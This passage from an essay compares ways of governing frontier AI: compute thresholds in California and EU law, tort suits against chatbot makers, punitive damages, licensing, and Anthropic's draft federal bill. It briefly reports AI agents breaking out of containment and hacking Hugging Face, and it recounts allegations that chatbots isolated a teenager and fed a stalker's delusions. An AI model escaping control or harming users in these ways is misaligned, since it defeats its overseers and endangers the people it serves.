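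California's Department of Technology must report each year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the state's definition, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires it to consider, among other criteria, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check this. Computing power meets both criteria much better than capability does. The department may therefore find that computing power is the easiest measure to defend under the statute but no longer tracks the statute's purpose.

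Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. In November, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, the governor recommended a stronger law with baseline standards for all AI companies, a power to order emergency shutdowns and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

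### Europe's lower line

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest that presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without a new Act. If Anthropic's models fall somewhat short of 10^26 operations, many of them are probably still covered in Europe.

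Legislators had already updated the AI Act once to keep up with the technology. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by use and had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators added a chapter on those models.

The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as the *National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay came because the technical standards companies would need to comply were not ready, not because the technology had changed. For now the duties are valid law with little practical effect, and the technology they cover in 2028 will be at least seven years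 newer than what the Commission had in mind when it first drafted them.

### Particular words or general ones

Lawyers have argued for decades over whether statutes should name specific technologies. The usual advice is to use general wording, such as the 1976 Copyright Act's reference to methods "now known or later developed." The law professor Paul Ohm argued the opposite in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). He saw it as a benefit that a statute naming a technology goes out of date, because legislators then have to reconsider a power they granted under other conditions.

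The copyright record is evidence against Ohm's argument that an outdated law sends people back to the legislature. The Audio Home Recording Act went out of date in 1999 and Congress has not replaced it. The jukebox exemption lasted for decades after the reason for it had gone. People go back to the legislature only if those who lose by the outdated law have the influence to get a new one. Ohm was writing about surveillance, where a lapse can leave the police without a power they want, and the police are good at asking for powers. When a safety law lapses, the developers it used to cover are free of it and have little reason to ask for another. Anthropic's request for a lower threshold is an exception. Ohm's argument is therefore stronger for laws that grant powers to the government than for laws that put duties on companies.

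In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), Brad Greenberg also criticized general wording in copyright law because it automatically applies to machines no legislator has thought about, whether or not the reasons for the rule still hold. For example, the broad language about transmission that Congress wrote for cable television was still in force 38 years later, when *Aereo* was decided, but nobody could say beforehand whether it covered Aereo's antennas.

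Defenders of general drafting can accept this and still prefer it. Courts can apply a vague rule to a new machine, whereas the Ninth Circuit found that the Audio Home Recording Act did not cover the Rio. Fair use is their best evidence, since Congress mentioned machines only in passing when it wrote the provision, and courts have used it in nearly every dispute about copying since 1978. The drawback is that judges must then decide each case, and their rulings on particular machines have lasted only as long as the earlier counts show.

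*Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), by Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian scholar of law and technology, separates four problems that new technology causes for law: conduct that no rule covers, uncertainty about how a rule applies, rules that reach too much or too little, and rules that have become obsolete. On this view, general drafting makes laws less prone to obsolescence but more uncertain, and which problem is worse depends on the subject. A librarian deciding whether to copy an article needs a numerical limit, but a court needs a general principle when a case involves a machine that nobody predicted.

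Under her categories, the 10^26 threshold only looks neutral. It mentions no design or method, but it assumes that a more capable model takes more computing to train, and it covers too little once that assumption weakens. *White-Smith*'s definition of a copy had the same flaw, since it named no machine but assumed a human reader.

A statute can instead set out its purpose and let an agency keep the number current. The music licence has worked this way since 1978, with long pauses, and the European Commission has a similar power over its threshold. California's legislators have considered the approach twice. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a new state division set the computing figure from 2027, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but a later California Assembly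 analysis records that legislators replaced that power with the annual recommendations. The objection to delegating is fair, because an unelected official could then extend a law with heavy penalties to companies the legislature never discussed. But changing California's figure now requires a new Act, and on section 108 the wait for one has lasted eighteen years so far.

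## The argument for governing frontier AI through lawsuits

A judge doesn't need a definition of "frontier model" to decide whether a company injured someone. American courts already hear claims about AI under tort law, most of which judges made, and no legislature had to act first. Some scholars think such suits could do much of the work of controlling the most capable systems. Their argument needs five premises:

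1. People whom a frontier system harms can sue over the conduct that made it dangerous.
2. The courts rule in time.
3. The ruling binds the makers of the next system.
4. Courts can order remedies that change what companies do, and settlements don't leave the law empty.
5. No other body would do better alone.

The copyright record is relevant mainly to timing and to whether a ruling applies to the next technology. It is an imperfect guide to tort suits because copyright is governed by one federal statute, while tort law varies by state.

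### Families against chatbot makers

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after using it. The company argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, so the family could use the law on defective goods. The law firm K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) points out that claims also proceeded against Google, the app founders' former employer, as a company further up the supply chain.

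In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described it as the first suit of its kind against the company. The parents allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family and lacked adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that his conversations with ChatGPT did not cause his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. His parents will have to show that the product's design was a substantial factor in his death.

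In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the Raines' suit with eleven others. The plaintiffs' motion discussed eight of the cases, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the five that involved deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that lawyers had told the court to expect 50 or more. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families were still waiting on 1 December to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

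People with injuries like these can get into court. Each case has a named victim and a single company, whose servers hold a record of the conversations. Many of the harms people fear from frontier AI would leave much less evidence. A hospital that loses its records to a hacker, for example, may never find out which model wrote the attack code.

Claims are harder to win when the victim never used the product. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Judges have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime. If a terrorist used a model to build a weapon, courts would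 face the same question on a much larger scale.

State attorneys general can sue without an injured client. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, in separate but coordinated suits. Florida had already sued in June. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The complaints also cite the agents that hacked Hugging Face, and Iowa's includes a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. That count comes closest to addressing the conduct that matters most for frontier AI, which mostly happens inside a company before anyone outside gets hurt.

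But deception claims may also discourage companies from making safety promises. The states fault OpenAI for not fulfilling a pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research. A rival that never made the pledge can't face that claim, so its lawyers may advise it to continue making no such promises.

### Harms nobody could pay for

Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, after agreeing earlier that year to settle five cases, including Garcia's. It reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reposted CNN article. Its debts exceeded $50 million. Investors had once valued the company at $1 billion, and Disney had offered $20 million for rights to its intellectual property. The chief executive blamed legal, regulatory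 and operational "headwinds", while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company cited high development costs, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the cause. Any family with an unpaid claim will now have to compete with the other creditors.

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. If an AI system could do $1 trillion of damage and its maker is worth $100 billion, the maker wouldn't bear the other $900 billion, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to be careful. No insurer could cover the difference, and the worst disasters might leave no courts to hear a lawsuit.

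*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, is the most developed case for relying on liability. Weil would make developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, as the law already does for people who use explosives. A jury in a negligence case tends to ask whether the company skipped a particular precaution, and seldom whether it should have released the system at all. Weil would also let courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident reveals a risk of a disaster too big to compensate, so that the company pays for that risk before the disaster happens.

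The size of such an award follows from three quantities. Let *H* be the loss in a catastrophe that nobody could compensate, *p* the chance of that catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the same flaw first causes a smaller accident over which somebody can sue. The company bears the full expected cost if the punitive damages *D* satisfy

*q* × *D* = *p* × *H*.

Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident that does $100 million of damage. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 billion. Dividing that by the 1 in 10 chance of the accident shows that *D* should be $10 billion, a hundred times the damage in the accident.

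American courts would probably not allow that. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. At nine to one, the award in the example would be $900 million, less than a tenth of what the formula requires. The Court also held in 2007 that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. Weil's supporters can point to earlier decisions that compared an award with the harm the defendant's conduct was likely to cause as well as the harm it caused, but it is hard to call a 1 in 10,000 chance "likely".

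Any error in *p* also changes the award by the same proportion. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, the formula gives an award of $100 billion under the first estimate and $100 million under the second. And if the catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first, the company never pays.

Weil fairly replies to doubts about the numbers that developers currently pay nothing for this risk, so charging them on a bad estimate may be better than charging nothing. He also favours requiring developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to study the risk. The constitutional limit is harder to get round. A legislature could avoid it by charging developers for the risk in advance, but that would no longer be governing AI through lawsuits.

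### Seven years to a last ruling

Five of the copyright cases show how long it can take to get an authoritative answer:

| Case | Suit filed | Trial-level decision | Last ruling | Years from filing to last ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams & Wilkins (library photocopying) | February 1968 | 1972 | February 1975 | 7.0 |
| Betamax | November 1976 | 1979 | January 1984 | 7.2 |
| Google Books | September 2005 | 2013 | April 2016 | 10.6 |
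| *Cox* | July 2018 | 2019 | March 2026 | 7.7 |
| *ROSS* | May 2020 | 2025 | September 2026 | 6.4 |

The median is 7.2 years. For Google Books, the last date is the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case, six months after the appeals court's opinion. *ROSS* may take even longer because the trial court still has claims to decide. These cases take longer than usual because most suits settle long before an appeal, but settled suits don't produce binding rulings.

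AI advances much faster than this. When the ARC Prize Foundation released its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles and the best models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70 per cent on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent, according to reviews by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. At the median pace, a suit filed on the day the test came out would end in mid-2033.

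A ruling doesn't become obsolete just because newer models score higher on tests. Of the nine copyright holdings that courts or Congress later weakened, only one was weakened mainly because the newer technology worked differently. In tort cases, courts decide whether a design was reasonably safe, and that standard can still apply after many generations of models. The main problem with delay is that companies have no ruling to follow in the meantime. Sony sold Betamaxes for more than eight years before it knew whether they were lawful. The delay did little harm, because the studios could have collected money afterwards if they had won. But money could not make up for an accident that killed thousands of people in the third year of a lawsuit.

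Courts can act quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions. About a week later, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order required little of the company. A judge would probably want much more evidence before cutting off hundreds of millions of users from a model on a week's notice.

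Trial judges can also issue ordinary rulings quickly. Judge Alsup ruled on Anthropic's training about ten months after the authors sued. Getting a ruling that other courts must follow takes longer.

The best reply to the complaint that lawsuits are slow is that companies don't wait for rulings. In October 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a year after Garcia sued and before any jury had heard a case. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. Both companies had other reasons to act, including bad publicity, and Senate Democrats were investigating Character.AI, but the suits very likely played some part. Lawsuits can therefore put pressure on a company within months, at least where the victims are sympathetic and easy to identify.

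### Whether a ruling would cover the next model

The coordinated suits in San Francisco allege that GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, is a defective product, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, before trial. If the families who sued win and an appeals court affirms, a narrow holding about that model would concern a product no longer in use, as the holding that Sony may sell the Betamax now does.

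The rule behind it would last longer. In a 1978 case about a construction vehicle that tipped over, the California Supreme Court held that a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The design is also defective if it caused the injury, unless the manufacturer proves that its benefits outweigh its risks. Putting that burden on the manufacturer helps plaintiffs who don't know how a machine works, and the test isn't limited to construction vehicles. But the test shares a weakness with fair use. A jury would have to apply it to each new model, with new experts, so a developer could know the rule and still not know whether its product passes.

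Tort law has one famous example of a ruling that outlasted the technology it concerned. In 1916 New York's highest court held the Buick car company liable to a driver whose wooden wheel had collapsed, though he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that a manufacturer owes care to anyone likely to use a product that will be dangerous if badly made. Courts across the country came to apply that principle to almost all manufactured products, so the ruling has lasted much better than most of the copyright holdings.

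State tort rulings are also safer than copyright rulings from being overturned by the U.S. Supreme Court. The Court ended the appeals courts' test for contributory infringement in a single decision, but it has no general power to overrule a state's judges on that state's own tort law. It could still end the suits by holding that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. The judge in Garcia refused to hold that at an early stage of the case, but her ruling doesn't bind other courts.

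The drawback of this protection is that the law develops one state at a time. Massachusetts didn't adopt the Buick rule until 1946, thirty years after New York. Nine state courts will now hear similar claims against OpenAI under nine sets of consumer laws, and they may not agree. A developer that sells the same model everywhere will tend to follow the strictest state whose courts it fears, which could quickly spread a good rule or a bad one.

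### What courts can order, and what settlements leave behind

Judges can award money or order a company to change its conduct. They are wary of redesigning products themselves, so in injury cases they mostly award money and let the company choose what to change.

Recent suits against social media companies suggest that this can have a cumulative effect. In March 2026, state courts in New Mexico and California reached verdicts against prominent platforms over harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). In August, Meta settled with dozens of states, though ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) says it still faced other litigation. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the Meta settlement may have encouraged the states to pursue OpenAI.

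Settlement also ends a case without making law. Because Garcia settled, no appeals court will use her case to decide whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output counts as protected speech, and both questions matter to later plaintiffs. Anthropic's settlement with authors likewise kept their case from reaching an appeals court.

Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) explains why making rules through lawsuits tends to favour companies. Someone who sues once cares about winning that suit, while a company that faces fifty similar suits also cares about the rules that will govern the rest. The company therefore has reason to settle the cases it expects to lose on appeal and fight the ones it expects to win. Over time the published decisions can come to favour it, even if every judge is fair.

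The imbalance is smaller in the AI suits than in most lawsuits. Tech Justice Law, the advocacy organisation behind many of the ChatGPT cases, had filed a dozen before it added four more in October. It can also choose its cases, although each family decides whether to accept a settlement offer. A state attorney general can hold out for a ruling, or for promises about future conduct.

In the tobacco settlement of 1998, cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states some $206 billion over 25 years and to give up billboards and cartoon characters, and no appeals court had to rule first. But the deal bound only the companies that signed it. To stop newer and smaller firms from undercutting the signers, state legislatures passed laws that made non-signers pay money into escrow. An AI settlement would likewise not bind a company founded later, or a foreign developer that publishes its model for anyone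 to download.

Courts can change what a defendant does, and settlements often change it faster than judgments. But other developers learn much less from a settlement than from a judgment about what the law requires.

### Regulators and licences

Liability might still be the best tool available if the others are worse. The economist Steven Shavell set out a way to compare them in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He asked four questions about any risky activity:

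- Do the companies know more about the risk than officials do? If so, it is better to let them decide on precautions and pay for their mistakes.
- Could a company pay for all the harm it might do? If not, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak.
- Would victims actually sue? They often don't when the harm is spread over many people, shows up late or has no obvious source.
- What does the system cost to run? Lawsuits cost money only when something goes wrong, but regulators must inspect everybody.

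Developers of frontier AI know far more than officials about their own models, which is a reason to rely on liability. But they couldn't pay for a catastrophe, victims of a diffuse harm may not know whom to sue, and there are few enough developers that inspecting each one is affordable. Shavell's questions therefore favour liability for ordinary injuries and regulation for the largest risks.

One strength of courts is that they can find a whole industry careless. In 1928 two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Neither had a working radio to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios then, and no regulation required them. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, reasoning that an entire trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A judge could apply the same reasoning if every AI developer skipped an obvious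 safety test.

A licensing office can stop a product before it hurts anyone. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for more evidence of safety, and the drug never went on general sale in the United States. Elsewhere it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. British families sued, but most of them didn't receive a settlement until 1973. The money could pay for some of the children's care, but the lawsuits came too late to prevent the injuries.

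*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) argues for government oversight through safety standards, registration so that officials know who is building what, and possibly licences for the most capable models. But officials need a test that predicts harm, as drug trials do. Nobody has anything as dependable for AI, so a licensing office could delay safe models and approve dangerous ones. Officials are also open to lobbying, and the thresholds they set can quickly go out of date, as California's experience with its computing threshold shows.

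In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law as a useful way to fill gaps that regulation leaves, but not as a replacement for rules set in advance, partly because some harms would be too large to compensate or too hard to trace to one developer. Weil would give liability a bigger role, though he too wants legislation on insurance. They disagree mainly about how much to trust officials to judge the risk of a system that its own developers don't fully understand.

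### Using both

American law already combines licensing with liability in several industries. The operator of a nuclear reactor, for example, needs a federal licence. Since 1957 it has also had to carry insurance, and every operator must now contribute to a common fund after a serious accident at any plant. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion, which is also the limit of the operators' liability. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. The same arrangement could work for a handful of AI developers, although capping their liability would leave damage above the cap uncompensated, as it does for reactors.

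Regulation can also make lawsuits easier to win. Four of the eight ChatGPT cases in the plaintiffs' motion rely partly on negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can itself count as carelessness. The jury then doesn't have to work out for itself what a careful company would have done. Lawsuits can also help regulators, because they force companies to hand over internal documents, which regulators can read once they come out at trial.

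Legislators have to decide whether a company that followed the rules can still lose in court. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't sue under state law over the design of a medical device that passed the FDA's strictest review. The next year it let a musician who had lost an arm sue a drug company, although the FDA had approved the drug's label. The Court ruled differently because Congress had expressly restricted state requirements for devices but not for drugs. If an AI law shields companies that comply, its rules need to be good, because courts won't be able to correct them through lawsuits.

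### A regulator that has to sue first

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the federal government block models, but only through a lawsuit. The Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington, D.C., would decide.

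Independent evaluators would check each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July. Both rely on outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The judge would not have to defer to the evaluators or the Commerce Department, and would have to consider how a blocking order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does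 not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

Calvin's point is stronger than it may sound, because the usual test for an ordinary emergency order weighs harm on both sides. Under Anthropic's wording, a judge could probably still consider the danger, since the government has to prove it, but the listed factors would lean towards release.

The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, twenty times the bill's threshold. But the disaster is unlikely to happen and nobody can say when it would, so a judge might reasonably refuse the order. The developer would also hold most of the evidence. The bill would let the government sue before the harm, which families can't do, but the government would have to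 prove a danger that usually becomes clear only afterwards.

A serious argument for requiring the government to go to court before banning an AI model is that a president could otherwise use a ban to punish a company that had annoyed him. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's own treatment by a "capricious" administration, and Mowshowitz wrote that the company seemed more afraid of enforcement against itself than of a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. Courts are a good protection against such abuse. But a bill could let the government stop a release for a few weeks while a judge heard the case, which would protect companies without leaving the public unprotected until the government proved its case.

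An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals sensible and said the company had been advocating them since June. Despite his criticism, Hashim thinks the draft's rules on security, escaped models and AI systems that do AI research improve on those in the FRONTIER Act.

The draft would also weaken the other lawsuits. It would override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and would stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would leave child safety laws alone, so the families' suits over chatbots could probably continue. But someone who sued over a larger accident could no longer argue that the developer had broken a state frontier law. Federal rules might not fill the gap, because only Congress, not the Commerce Department, could set standards for what counts as a safe model. After the criticism, Anthropic's head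 of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.
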